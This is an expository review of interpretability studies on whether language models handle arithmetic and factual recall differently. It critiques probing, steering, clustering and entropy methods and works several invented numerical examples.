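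GPT-J is an old and weak model, but Nikankin and colleagues later found much the same layout in Llama3-8B. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last token, and MLPs from about the middle of the network onward produce the answer. The components the researchers identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these sums, by a measure based on the correct answer's score.

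In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated the question by looking for the training documents that made a model's answers more likely. They used two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and a sample of 5 million training documents. For each model, they used 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or linear equations. Retraining a model without each document in turn would be impractical, so they used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a document had counted for slightly more or less in training.

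Documents that influenced a model's answer to one mathematical question tended to have a similar influence on its answers to other questions of the same type. Most factual questions showed no such correlation. Ruis and colleagues also searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer to each question. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, compared with 7.4% and 0% of the mathematical questions. Documents showing how to calculate a slope, in code or in formulas, ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger.

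The mathematical questions also resembled each other on the surface, which could have produced the correlation. Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with control questions that looked similar but needed no step-by-step reasoning, and these mostly did not correlate. They still thought some of the original correlation came from how the models formatted their steps.

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they also found the answer to an intermediate step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, in documents outside the top 500. A sum like "2 + 2 =" can therefore appear in the training data without the documents that contain it having much influence on the model's answer.

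Ruis and colleagues sampled only a small part of the training data, and they acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents outside the sample, though they consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. The mathematical questions were also easier for the models, which solved at least 80% of each mathematical task, whereas the researchers chose the factual questions so that half of the answers were wrong.

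### Evidence against a clean divide

Merullo and colleagues found that arithmetic depends on the same part of a model's weights as memorised text and, to a lesser degree, factual recall. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the model's error in predicting the next token rises when the weights change slightly in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, the loss curves sharply in a few directions. These directions differ between passages, so each looks nearly flat when the loss is averaged over many texts, while directions that matter for many texts stay curved. Removing the flat directions from the weights should therefore remove memorised passages and leave general abilities intact.

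The researchers ran about 20 million tokens of text through OLMo-2 7B, an open model. For each MLP weight matrix, they recorded the inputs and the gradients at the output, which show how the loss responds to that output. From these they split the matrix into components, each linking one input direction $j$ to one output direction $i$, and gave each the score

$$\Pi_{ij} = \lambda_i \mu_j$$

where $\mu_j$ measures how strongly the inputs use direction $j$ and $\lambda_i$ how strongly the gradients use direction $i$. In three of the later layers, they kept the highest-scoring components until these made up 60% of the total score, and set the rest to zero. The model kept very different shares of its original accuracy on different tasks:

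| Kind of task | Accuracy kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

After the edit, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem, the model wrote the same steps as before and correctly found flocks of 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model answered from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page.

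The edit hurt performance on arithmetic and recall from memory but not on logic or questions with a source text, so the split is not between mathematics and facts. Results also differed within BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, where accuracy on true-or-false expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2% and accuracy on counting objects fell from 62.4% to 39.6%. Among facts, the edit barely affected common relations, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies dropped by 78%.

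Models don't necessarily memorise arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues concede that the removed directions may contain precise mechanisms for calculation, which are needed for little of the training text. The comparison with BalancedSubnet, another method for removing memorised text, gives this some support. BalancedSubnet cut exact recitation of training passages from 99.9% to 6.0%, close to the 3.4% that the curvature edit achieved, but GSM8K accuracy only fell to 61.0%. However, BalancedSubnet left 60.0% of memorised historical quotations intact, against 16.1% for the curvature edit, so the comparison isn't decisive.

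The same explanation would reconcile these results with those of Ruis and colleagues. Different sums may share a procedure, as the influence scores suggest, but that procedure may still look like a rarely used part of the network in an average over all kinds of text.

Nikankin and colleagues studied the late MLPs more closely by giving models prompts such as "226 - 68 =" and recording how each important neuron responded to different pairs of numbers. In Llama3-8B, one neuron responded strongly to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the tokens in that range. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers assigned 91% of these neurons to simple rules, such as a range for the result or a pattern in one of the numbers.

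An invented example shows how such rules can combine to give a correct answer. Suppose one neuron promotes results from 150 to 180, another promotes results ending in 8, and a third promotes results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Each neuron promotes many numbers, but 158 is the only one that all three promote.

To check that the model uses these rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the sums covered by the rule fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and usually fell less on other sums. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table of answers. The model memorises the rules, but can combine them to produce answers it has never stored.

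The researchers chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people recognise, so they may have missed others. The models also treated numbers up to some limit as single tokens, and models that split numbers into digits may calculate differently. Still, the finding makes it hard to classify a quick sum as computation or memory. It is neither recall of a single fact nor the kind of search that Nwadike and colleagues call reasoning.

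### Naming the categories without knowing the process

Arithmetic and factual recall seem to use partly different components and to draw on training data in different ways. This is evidence that the two tasks differ, but it doesn't justify calling one "reasoning" and the other "memory". If researchers have not traced the process, they can name the categories by what they controlled, for example "additions of two numbers, answered without written steps" and "questions about one fact, answered without a source text". They would then report that a method separates these two tasks in a particular model. They can state the suspected process as a hypothesis, and use "computation" only for prompts where changing an intermediate result changed the answer to match.

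Adding a few categories would help show which difference a method responds to. If it gives similar scores to sums and to questions that only require copying a number, it is probably responding to numerals. If it groups sums with trivia but not with logic puzzles, it may be detecting dependence on the specialised weights that Merullo and colleagues removed. If it groups two-hop questions with sums but not with simple factual questions, the number of steps becomes a more likely explanation than the digits.

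## What separation means and how studies measure it

The claim that a method separates sums from trivia can mean three things. The two categories may have different average scores, the score may sort individual prompts into the right category, or the prompts may form distinct clusters with few in between. Only distinct clusters would suggest that the model has two cognitive regimes, or ways of processing a prompt.

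### From hidden states to a score

Real hidden states have a thousand numbers or more, but the calculation is the same with two. The table below gives invented two-number hidden states for three sums and three trivia questions, with a score explained in the next steps.

| Prompt | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sum 1 | (6, 5) | 3.7 |
| Sum 2 | (4, 7) | 4.1 |
| Sum 3 | (2, 3) | −0.3 |
| Trivia 1 | (1, 0) | −3.3 |
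| Trivia 2 | (−1, 0) | −4.5 |
| Trivia 3 | (3, 3) | 0.3 |

The average hidden state is (4, 5) for the sums and (1, 1) for the trivia questions, so the mean-difference direction is

$$d = \mu_{\text{sums}} - \mu_{\text{trivia}} = (4, 5) - (1, 1) = (3, 4)$$

This vector has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a vector of length 1, $\hat{d} = (0.6, 0.8)$. To score a prompt, Nabi subtracts the average of all the hidden states used for fitting, here $\mu = (2.5, 3)$, and projects the result onto the direction:

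$$s(x) = (h(x) - \mu)^{\top} \hat{d}$$

The first sum's score is (6 − 2.5) × 0.6 + (5 − 3) × 0.8 = 3.7. The score measures how far a prompt lies toward the sums along the line joining the two averages. Differences at right angles to that line don't affect it.

With a threshold of 0, the score puts four of the six prompts in the right category, and with a threshold of 2, five. The formula for AUROC, which needs no threshold, is

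$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_S\, n_T} \sum_{x \in S} \sum_{x' \in T} \mathbf{1}[s(x) > s(x')]$$

$S$ and $T$ are the sets of sums and trivia questions, $n_S$ and $n_T$ are their sizes, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the sum scores higher, 0 if it scores lower, and one half if they tie. The sum scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

No threshold on this score sorts all six prompts, because the mean-difference direction depends only on the averages, not on how the points spread around them. A linear probe can use any direction. If its score is twice the second number minus the first, the sums get 4, 10 and 4 and the trivia questions get −1, 1 and 3, so a threshold of 3.5 sorts all six.

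In Nabi's study, the mean-difference direction at its best layer sorted held-out prompts as well as the full probe did, so one number per prompt was enough.

Perfect separation does not make the direction a fixed part of the model. Nabi also examined a version of the model trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. A newly fitted probe still had an AUROC of 1.00, but the old and new mean-difference directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees. If two groups are far apart, many directions will separate them, so a perfect AUROC is little help in finding the direction the model uses, if it uses one at all.

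### Averages, sorting and clusters

A method's average scores can differ reliably between two categories even when the scores barely help to sort individual prompts. Suppose the scores in each category follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the averages are 0.3 standard deviations apart. With 1,000 prompts per category, the difference would be almost seven times its standard error, far too large to attribute to chance. But the AUROC would be 0.58, and sorting new prompts by score would be little better than guessing.

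If the averages are two standard deviations apart instead, the AUROC rises to 0.92, and a threshold halfway between them sorts 84% of the prompts correctly. But when the scores of both categories are plotted together, with equal numbers from each, they form a single hump, so no one could find the two groups without the labels.

A common measure of clustering is the silhouette score. For each prompt $i$, let $a(i)$ be the average distance to the other prompts in its own group and $b(i)$ the average distance to the prompts in the nearest other group. Then

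$$\mathrm{sil}(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max(a(i),\, b(i))}$$

The silhouette is close to 1 for a prompt well inside a tight group that is far from the others, 0 for one on the border between two groups, and negative for one that is closer to the other group. The scores in the table give the second sum $a$ = 2.4 and $b$ = 6.6, so its silhouette is 0.64. The third sum, which lies among the trivia questions, has a silhouette of −0.38. The average over all six prompts is 0.28.

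AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it cannot detect a gap between categories. If ten prompts score 1 through 10, and the lower five are trivia questions and the upper five are sums, the AUROC is 1.0, even though the step from 5 to 6, where the category changes, is no larger than any other. If the trivia questions instead scored between 1.0 and 1.4 and the sums between 9.6 and 10.0, the AUROC would still be 1.0.

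The silhouette score does distinguish the two cases: it is 0.56 for the even scale and 0.98 for the tight groups. But someone who has not seen the individual points may take 0.56 as respectable evidence of clusters, even though those points are spaced as evenly as possible. A silhouette score needs to be compared with the score for similar data without clusters.

The meaning of a silhouette score also depends on where the groups come from. If the researcher uses the panel's categories as groups, the score measures whether sums and trivia form clusters. If an algorithm finds the groups, a high score means only that the prompts form some clusters, which may reflect the prompts' language or length rather than their categories.

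### Hong and colleagues' reasoning direction

Hong and colleagues make the most developed case that one direction separates reasoning from memory. They studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8B, Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B, eight models in all. Their reasoning questions included GSM8K and MGSM, which contains GSM8K problems translated into ten other languages. Their memory questions included PopQA, which asks short factual questions such as who wrote a book, and the humanities part of C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions.

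The reasoning and memory questions both came from MMLU-Pro, which has over 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, with ten answer options per question. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question needed on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted questions above 0.5 as reasoning and the rest as memory.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. When the hidden states were plotted along the two strongest of these directions, a straight line divided most of the reasoning questions from most of the memory questions in all four base models. In all eight models, the hidden states of reasoning questions mostly pointed along the reasoning direction and those of memory questions mostly against it, especially in the middle layers. In three of the four families, the pattern was nearly the same with and without instruction tuning, so the models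 probably acquired it in their original training.

PCA doesn't use the labels, so the separation in the plots is more persuasive than a fitted probe's would be. But the researchers picked datasets that differ sharply, and a difference between datasets tends to dominate such a plot. The separation looks good in the plots, but it's hard to compare with Nabi's because the researchers give no AUROC or held-out accuracy.

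Hong and colleagues argue from the variety of their data that the direction does not simply reflect vocabulary. In each model, the same direction separated every reasoning set from every memory set, whether the questions were multiple-choice or open, and in English or Chinese. A German word problem about planting geraniums and an English question about the strength of a magnetic pulse share almost no words, but both fell on the reasoning side. Within MMLU-Pro, where every question has the same format, questions from subjects as different as physics and history fell on the same side if they needed similar amounts of reasoning.

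This is a good argument against any explanation based on particular words, one language or one question format, and a much stronger one than a single pair of datasets could provide. But it does not rule out a property that all the reasoning sets share, and numbers are an obvious candidate. Word problems contain numbers in every language, and the instructions for rating MMLU-Pro had GPT-4o add 0.5 if a question contained numerical values or percentages, and another 0.3 for each calculation step. A question with a number therefore needed only one calculation step to pass the threshold, unless something else lowered its rating.

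The instructions also classed humanities questions as memory questions. One of their worked examples, a legal question about a landlord's liability, is scored 0.35 because it is "humanities-oriented", even though the accompanying explanation acknowledges that it needs multi-step reasoning. Three of the researchers rated 100 questions using the same instructions and agreed closely with GPT-4o. Their agreement confirms that GPT-4o applied the instructions consistently, but leaves open whether the instructions measure reasoning. A better test would add questions that contain numbers but need no calculation, like the pens question that Stolfo and colleagues used as a control.

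### A scale or a switch

Some of Hong and colleagues' results suggest a scale, although they describe the direction as moving a model between a "thinking mode" and a "memorization mode", which suggests two regimes. They compared MMLU-Pro questions' projections onto the direction with the questions' GPT-4o ratings, using the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two lists agree in order. The correlation was 0.840 for the Llama3-8B base model and 0.752 for Mistral-7B, and they take this as evidence of a gradual spectrum.

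Two clusters could produce a correlation of this size even if the projection had no relation to the rating within each cluster. If half of the questions formed a low cluster and half a high cluster, and the clusters matched the ratings below and above 0.5 exactly, the Spearman correlation would still be 0.75. The researchers also built the direction from groups defined by the ratings, so some of the agreement was guaranteed.

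The better evidence for a scale is that the projections rose progressively from one rating level to the next. Calculating the correlation separately for questions rated above 0.5 and those rated below would settle the matter. If it stayed high within each half, there would be a scale, but if it vanished, the overall correlation would come from the jump between the two groups.

Results on coding prompts also support using a scale. On two collections of short programming problems, MBPP and HumanEval, the hidden states of the Llama and Mistral base models lay near the boundary between the two groups. Hong and colleagues explain this by saying that programming needs both memory and reasoning. That may be right, but a score built from word problems and trivia could also place a prompt in the middle because it resembles neither and the direction is irrelevant to it. Measuring where a shopping list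 or a string of random words falls on the same scale would help to decide between these explanations.

### Steering along the direction

In their steering experiments, Hong and colleagues added a multiple of the mean-difference vector $r$ at one layer, for all tokens of the question:

$$h'(x) = h(x) + \alpha\, r$$

In the two-dimensional example, $r$ is (3, 4). With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the first trivia question moves from (1, 0) to (2.5, 2), and its score rises from −3.3 to −0.8, closer to the scores of the sums. The researchers used a positive $\alpha$ for reasoning questions and a negative one for memory questions, and tuned its size in steps of 0.05 on validation questions. The table gives the base models' accuracy in percent before and after steering.

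| Test | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-9B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, memory part | 41.1 → 48.3 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 19.4 → 25.0 |
| PopQA | 33.4 → 35.6 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 19.2 → 20.1 |
| C-Eval, humanities | 45.2 → 47.4 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 26.0 → 28.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning part | 24.2 → 33.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 11.3 → 16.5 |
| GSM8K | 49.0 → 53.1 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 11.5 → 12.3 |
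| MGSM | 28.5 → 34.6 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 10.1 → 11.3 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases and stayed the same in the other two. The largest gain was 15.5 percentage points, but the median was 2.2. MMLU-Pro accounts for most of the improvement, with an average gain of 7.8 points against 2.0 on the other tests. Steering would be expected to work best on MMLU-Pro, since the ratings from that test also helped to define the direction. Steering may also have raised the MMLU-Pro scores simply by making the models more likely to reach one of the ten options within the limit of 200 tokens per answer.

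Hong and colleagues report no comparison with a random vector of the same length, added at the same layer and tuned in the same way. Such a vector might also raise accuracy, for example by making answers shorter. The table therefore shows that pushing the hidden states along this direction can help, but not that it helps more than pushing them along a random one.

Varying the vector's strength, $\alpha$, gives more convincing evidence. As $\alpha$ rose above zero, all four models improved on GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic, a set of 5,000 problems made by changing the numbers and other details in 100 GSM8K templates. As $\alpha$ fell below zero, accuracy dropped on GSM-Symbolic and rose on the memory part of MMLU-Pro. A vector that merely disturbed the model, or only made its answers tidier, would probably not help with one kind of question while harming the other.

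With a negative $\alpha$, performance fell less on GSM8K than on GSM-Symbolic, and at $\alpha = -0.05$ it improved slightly on GSM8K. Hong and colleagues infer that the models had seen GSM8K problems in training and partly answered them from memory. This inference fits their interpretation of the direction but also depends on it. A test of whether the models remember those problems would have to be independent of the direction.

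They also looked at 184 MMLU-Pro questions where the projection contradicted the GPT-4o rating and Llama3-8B gave a wrong answer. After they moved the projections to match the ratings, the model got 21% right. In one case, it had originally answered that quadrupling a sound wave's frequency would cut its speed to a quarter, and after the change it correctly answered that the speed stays the same. However, because the model had answered all these questions wrong, its accuracy could only go up. Random guessing among ten options would get about 10% right, so that is the fair baseline for the 21%. The experiment also doesn't show how many correct answers the same change would have made wrong.

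### A classifier with 37 features

A method can also combine many measurements instead of looking for one direction. In *RADAR*, Kattamuri, Fartale and colleagues (2025) built a classifier to detect when a model answers a test question from memory because the question was in its training data. For each prompt, they calculated 37 features of the internal activity of DialoGPT-medium, an older Microsoft model made for conversation. Some features describe how the model's confidence in its next token changes from layer to layer, and the others are meant to describe its mechanisms. They then combined the votes of four standard classifiers to decide whether the prompt called for recall or reasoning.

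Kattamuri and colleagues fitted the classifiers on 30 prompts, half of each kind, and tested them on 100 others. Overall accuracy was 93%:

| Test prompts | Correct |
|---|---|
| Clear recall | 20 of 20 |
| Clear reasoning | 20 of 20 |
| Complex reasoning | 30 of 30 |
| Ambiguous | 23 of 30 (76.7%) |

Only the ambiguous prompts could test the classifier, since the others are easy to tell apart by reading them. Accuracy was 97.7% on all recall prompts and 89.3% on all reasoning prompts. The only whole numbers that fit are 43 of 44 and 50 of 56. Subtracting the clear and complex prompts leaves 24 ambiguous recall prompts, of which the classifier got 23 right, and six ambiguous reasoning prompts, of which it got none right. Its total of 23 out of 30 is one fewer than it would have scored by answering "recall" every time, so it showed no ability to tell reasoning from recall on these prompts.

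One of those six was "What is the sum of 10 and 15?", which Kattamuri and colleagues label as reasoning. They label "2 + 2 equals" as recall. Both labels are reasonable guesses, but DialoGPT-medium may have memorised either sum, both or neither, and the paper reports no check of the model's answers. The classifier may have been right to call 10 + 15 recall. If the model cannot work out how many items remain after a shop sells 30% of 100, its activity on that prompt is not an example of reasoning.

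The labels also follow the prompts' wording. "The capital of France is" counts as recall and "If X is the capital of France, then X is" as reasoning, although both depend on the same fact. A rule that labels a prompt as reasoning if it starts with "If" is right for seven of the eight example prompts printed in the paper. It gets the prompt about the sum of 10 and 15 wrong, as did the classifier. Eight prompts are too few to prove that the classifier relied on the same cue, but the results don't require another explanation.

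The features are less varied than their number suggests. Two of them have names that suggest separate mechanisms for facts and for reasoning, but both are functions of $\bar{H}$, the average attention entropy, which measures how widely the model's attention heads spread their attention over the tokens:

$$A_{\text{fact}} = \frac{1}{\bar{H} + \epsilon}, \qquad A_{\text{reason}} = \frac{\bar{H}}{3}$$

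The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny and only prevents division by zero. If $\bar{H}$ is 1.5, the factual score is 0.67 and the reasoning score is 0.50. If $\bar{H}$ is 2, the factual score is 0.50 and the reasoning score is 0.67. The product of the two scores is one third for every prompt, so one can't rise unless the other falls. If recall prompts score higher on the factual feature and lower on the reasoning feature, the two results are therefore a single finding about entropy.

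Six more features are simple functions of the same average, including "ablation robustness" and "activation patching effect", which are computed without any ablation or patching. Kattamuri and colleagues describe these features as proxies, but a reader who sees only the names could easily conclude that several independent lines of evidence agree.

They also report that a combined recall score averaged 0.933 on recall prompts and 0.375 on reasoning prompts, and call this clear separability. Two averages alone can't show clear separability, although the classifier's results on the clear prompts show that those prompts can be sorted.

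### When a cluster deserves to be called a regime

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, goes furthest in treating geometry as evidence of different kinds of thinking. The study compares Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-70B on GSM8K, a set of US Supreme Court opinions to classify, the science questions of GPQA, and HumanEval. From over 25,000 written solutions, it derives three "phases" of reasoning, largely from two measures. One is the silhouette score. The other is alignment, which starts from the displacement $\Delta_i$, the hidden state at the last token of solution $i$ minus the hidden state at the last token of its prompt. Alignment is the average cosine similarity between each displacement and the average displacement $\bar{\Delta}$:

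$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \bar{\Delta}}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\, \lVert \bar{\Delta} \rVert}$$

Alignment is 1 if every solution moves the hidden state in the same direction. In law, alignment rose from 0.72 in the smaller model to 0.94 in the larger one, and the silhouette score rose from 0.07 to 0.26. Anderson calls this change crystallization. In code, the silhouette score rose from 0.13 to 0.42, the highest in the study, with an alignment of 0.63. Anderson labels code "lattice" and mathematics and science "liquid".

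The names don't match the numbers very well. Anderson calls law crystalline and mathematics liquid, but alignment was higher in mathematics, at 0.95 to 0.96, than in law. He calls mathematics liquid because its low clustering and its dimensionality hardly changed with model size, which is not the same as a lack of order. Alignment may also depend on how solutions end. The mathematics and law prompts included an instruction to give the answer after a fixed word such as "Final:", which would make the last hidden states resemble each other. The code prompts had no such instruction, and code had the lowest alignment.

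The silhouette scores measure how the prompts cluster within each domain. Anderson reduced each domain's hidden states to 50 dimensions and applied k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups around central points. The study tried several numbers of groups and kept the highest silhouette score. The 0.42 is the score for the 164 HumanEval prompts divided into five groups, so it isn't evidence that code and mathematics occupy different regions.

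The silhouette score of 0.42 is hard to interpret because Anderson gives no score for comparable data without clusters. The even scale of ten prompts scored 0.56, but it had only one dimension. Points scattered evenly in 50 dimensions usually score much closer to zero, so 0.42 may well reflect real structure. But if a few of the 50 dimensions contain most of the variation, the prompts may behave more like points on a line. Picking the best of several numbers of groups also raises the score.

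Even real clusters might not be regimes. Anderson suggests that the five groups are programming strategies such as iteration and recursion. But the clustering used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and Anderson does not report checking which problems fell into which group. The groups could instead reflect whether a problem is about text, numbers or lists, or how long the prompt is. Anderson acknowledges that the datasets differ in size, difficulty and answer format, and that two models from one family can't show whether a change with scale is sudden.

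A cluster should be called a "regime" only if it reappears with new prompts and contains prompts that the model processes in the same way. Researchers could test the second requirement by editing prompts. If the groups in HumanEval correspond to strategies, a problem should stay in its group when its variables are renamed and its description is rewritten, but change groups when the same words describe a task that needs recursion instead of a loop.

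A gap between clusters may appear only because the panel has no prompts there. A panel of school word problems and trivia questions leaves out nearly everything in between, so even a smooth scale would look like two clusters. Researchers can fill the gap with a graded series, such as sums with one, two, three and more steps, matched in length by adding irrelevant numbers. If the method's output rises a little with every step, it measures an amount. If the output stays level and then jumps, and the model starts making different kinds of errors at the same point, two regimes are a reasonable explanation.

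## What degenerate prompts check

Degenerate prompts remove structure from the input, while shuffled labels remove it from the labels and untrained networks remove it from the weights. Some degenerate prompts still cause strong activity inside the model, even though they look empty.

### Three meanings of "degenerate"

Researchers use the word "degenerate" for inputs, outputs and statistics. A degenerate input has little or no meaning, like "the the the the". A degenerate output is text in which the model is stuck in a loop. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, define a loop of length $n$ as a sequence of tokens $w_t$ in which, from some point $T$ onward,

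$$w_t = w_{t+n} \quad \text{for all } t \geq T$$

A degenerate statistic is either undefined or has the same value whatever the data. For example, the first principal component of two points always explains all of their variance, so a figure of 100% is uninformative.

Each of these can occur without the others. Mahaut and Franzon gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences and always chose the most probable next token. The models fell into repetition in 82% of cases, although nothing was wrong with the inputs. A sensible prompt can also make a statistic undefined. The measure of how sharply the path through the hidden states turns averages over $L - 2$ turns for a prompt of $L$ tokens, so a two-token prompt makes it divide by zero.

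### Four degenerate prompts and what to expect from them

The usual degenerate prompts remove different things:

| Prompt | Example | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated token | "the the the the" | Length, one real word | Variety, grammar, meaning |
| Random tokens | "lamp seven of carbon jump" | Length, variety | Normal word frequencies, grammar, meaning of the whole |
| Shuffled words | "Peru the is What of capital ?" | Length, every word, the topic | Word order, grammar |
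| Near-empty prompt | "?" | A valid input | Length and nearly all content |

Shuffling is the mildest of the four and sometimes leaves the question answerable. A model may still answer "Lima" to the shuffled question, and shuffling "5+2" can produce "2+5", which has the same answer. A researcher therefore has to check the model's answers before assuming that shuffled prompts have lost their content.

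Researchers should write down the results they expect before running the method, because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. If repetition lowers a score, they can say the model "compressed" the text, and if it raises the score, they can say the model was "confused". The next table gives reasonable predictions for two kinds of method: a score that is supposed to rise with the amount of computation, and prompt entropy, which measures how widely the tokens' hidden states spread out.

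| Prompt | Computation score | Prompt entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated token | Low, whichever word it is | Close to 0 |
| Random tokens | Low | Above ordinary text of the same length, at least in early layers |
| Shuffled words | Lower than for the original sum, if the model no longer solves it | Same as the original at the input, possibly different later |
| Single token | Low | 0, whatever the token |

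In models that do not add a position vector to each token, prompt entropy at the input should be exactly the same for the shuffled text as for the original. Before the first layer, both texts have the same vectors in a different order, and prompt entropy ignores order. If the two entropy values differ there, the researcher's code has a mistake. Any difference in later layers must come from the way the model combines tokens.

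### Prompt entropy on repeated, random and longer text

To calculate prompt entropy, the researcher puts the hidden states of a prompt's tokens into a matrix $Z$, one row per token. The product $K = ZZ^{\top}$ contains the inner product of every pair of tokens. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ measure how much of the tokens' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and dividing them by their sum, $\mathrm{tr}(K)$, gives shares $p_i$ that add up to 1. Skean and colleagues use a family of entropies with a parameter $\alpha$, and mostly its limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1:

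$$S_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_i p_i^{\alpha}, \qquad S_1(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\mathrm{tr}(K)}$$

If two tokens have the same hidden state, (1, 0), all four entries of $K$ are 1 and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. Their shares of the trace are 1 and 0, so the entropy is 0. If the hidden states are (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, $K$ is the identity matrix, both shares are one half, and the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. For $N$ tokens, the maximum entropy is log $N$. If every hidden state is zero, the trace is zero and the entropy is undefined.

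In *Does Representation Matter?*, an earlier version of the study, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024) made degenerate prompts from 1,000 passages of Wikipedia articles by giving each token a certain probability of being replaced. For repetition, they used a token from the same passage, so a sentence about the first gold dollars became "Mint records Mint Mint Mint gold dollars". For randomness, they drew the replacement from the model's whole vocabulary. Raising the probability made the text gradually more degenerate, which is more informative than comparing only the two extremes.

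In Pythia-410M, repetition lowered entropy most in the middle layers, while random tokens raised it mainly in the first few layers. The replacements did not change the number of tokens, so length cannot explain either effect.

Skean and colleagues conclude that the model recognises repetition and discards what is redundant, but part of the drop in entropy comes from the text itself. Suppose a passage has 100 different tokens whose input vectors have equal length and are at right angles, so the entropy is log 100, or 4.61. Replacing half of them with one repeated token gives one share of 0.5 and 50 shares of 0.01, which lowers the entropy to 2.65 before the model has done any processing. Only a further fall in later layers is evidence about the model's processing. Random tokens rarely include the same word twice, while ordinary text often repeats "the" and commas, so we would expect random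 tokens to have higher entropy in early layers because of the input alone.

In a third test, Skean and colleagues gave the model random prompts of increasing length, and raw entropy rose. This follows from the maximum entropy for $N$ tokens, log $N$, which is 2.30 for ten tokens and 6.91 for a thousand. A word problem of 100 tokens can therefore have higher raw entropy than a sum of ten tokens just because it is longer. Researchers can divide by log $N$ to put all prompts on a scale from 0 to 1, but for a single token this means dividing 0 by 0. It may not remove the effect of length either, since Skean and colleagues found that their normalised entropy also grew with length, though more slowly. Comparing prompts of equal length is safer.

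Ordinary prompts can also have low entropy, so low entropy does not show that a prompt is degenerate. When Skean and colleagues ran transformers on questions from a medical chatbot dataset, the distribution of entropies in some middle layers had two separate peaks. They checked whether prompt length, medical difficulty or overlap with the training data explained the peaks, and none of them did. Nobody has identified why some of these ordinary questions have much lower entropy than others.

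### Intrinsic dimension and shuffled text

Intrinsic dimension, another measure of how a prompt's tokens spread out, is the number of independent directions in which a set of points extends locally. Points along a curled wire have three coordinates each, but their intrinsic dimension is 1 because the wire runs only forwards and backwards from any point.

Researchers can estimate it from the distances between neighbours. In many dimensions, most of the space around a point is far out, so the second-nearest neighbour is barely farther away than the nearest. Let $r_{i,1}$ and $r_{i,2}$ be the distances from point $i$ to these two neighbours. If the points are spread evenly at that scale, the simplest estimate for $N$ points is

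$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \left( r_{i,2} / r_{i,1} \right)}$$

If the second neighbour is typically 65% farther away than the first, the average logarithm of the distance ratio is 0.5 and the estimated dimension is 2. If it is only about 11% farther away, the average is 0.1 and the estimate is 10. For identical hidden states, both distances are zero, so the ratio is undefined and the formula gives no estimate.

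In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) used a version of this estimate with the second and fourth neighbours to study shuffled text. They ran the first 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 texts through Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. They shuffled each text by cutting it into blocks and putting the blocks in random order. The blocks had 256 tokens at the mildest level and one token at the most severe. Every shuffled text contained the same tokens as the original.

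The intrinsic dimension peaked in the early to middle layers, and the peak was higher for shuffled text. In Llama 3 8B, the peak for one scientific text rose with the level of shuffling. Graded shuffling suits a degeneracy probe because it increases disorder while keeping the vocabulary and length fixed. The graded series covers only that one text, but the comparison between intact and fully shuffled text covers all 2,244.

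It is less clear what the measure responds to. Viswanathan and colleagues also calculated each prompt's average surprisal, which is high when the model gives low probabilities to the tokens that come next. In all four models, intact prompts with higher surprisal had higher intrinsic dimension, starting in the early layers. Shuffled text is hard to predict, so its higher peak may reflect unpredictability rather than the loss of grammar or meaning itself. If so, a meaningful but unpredictable text, such as a list of serial numbers, might also have high intrinsic dimension.

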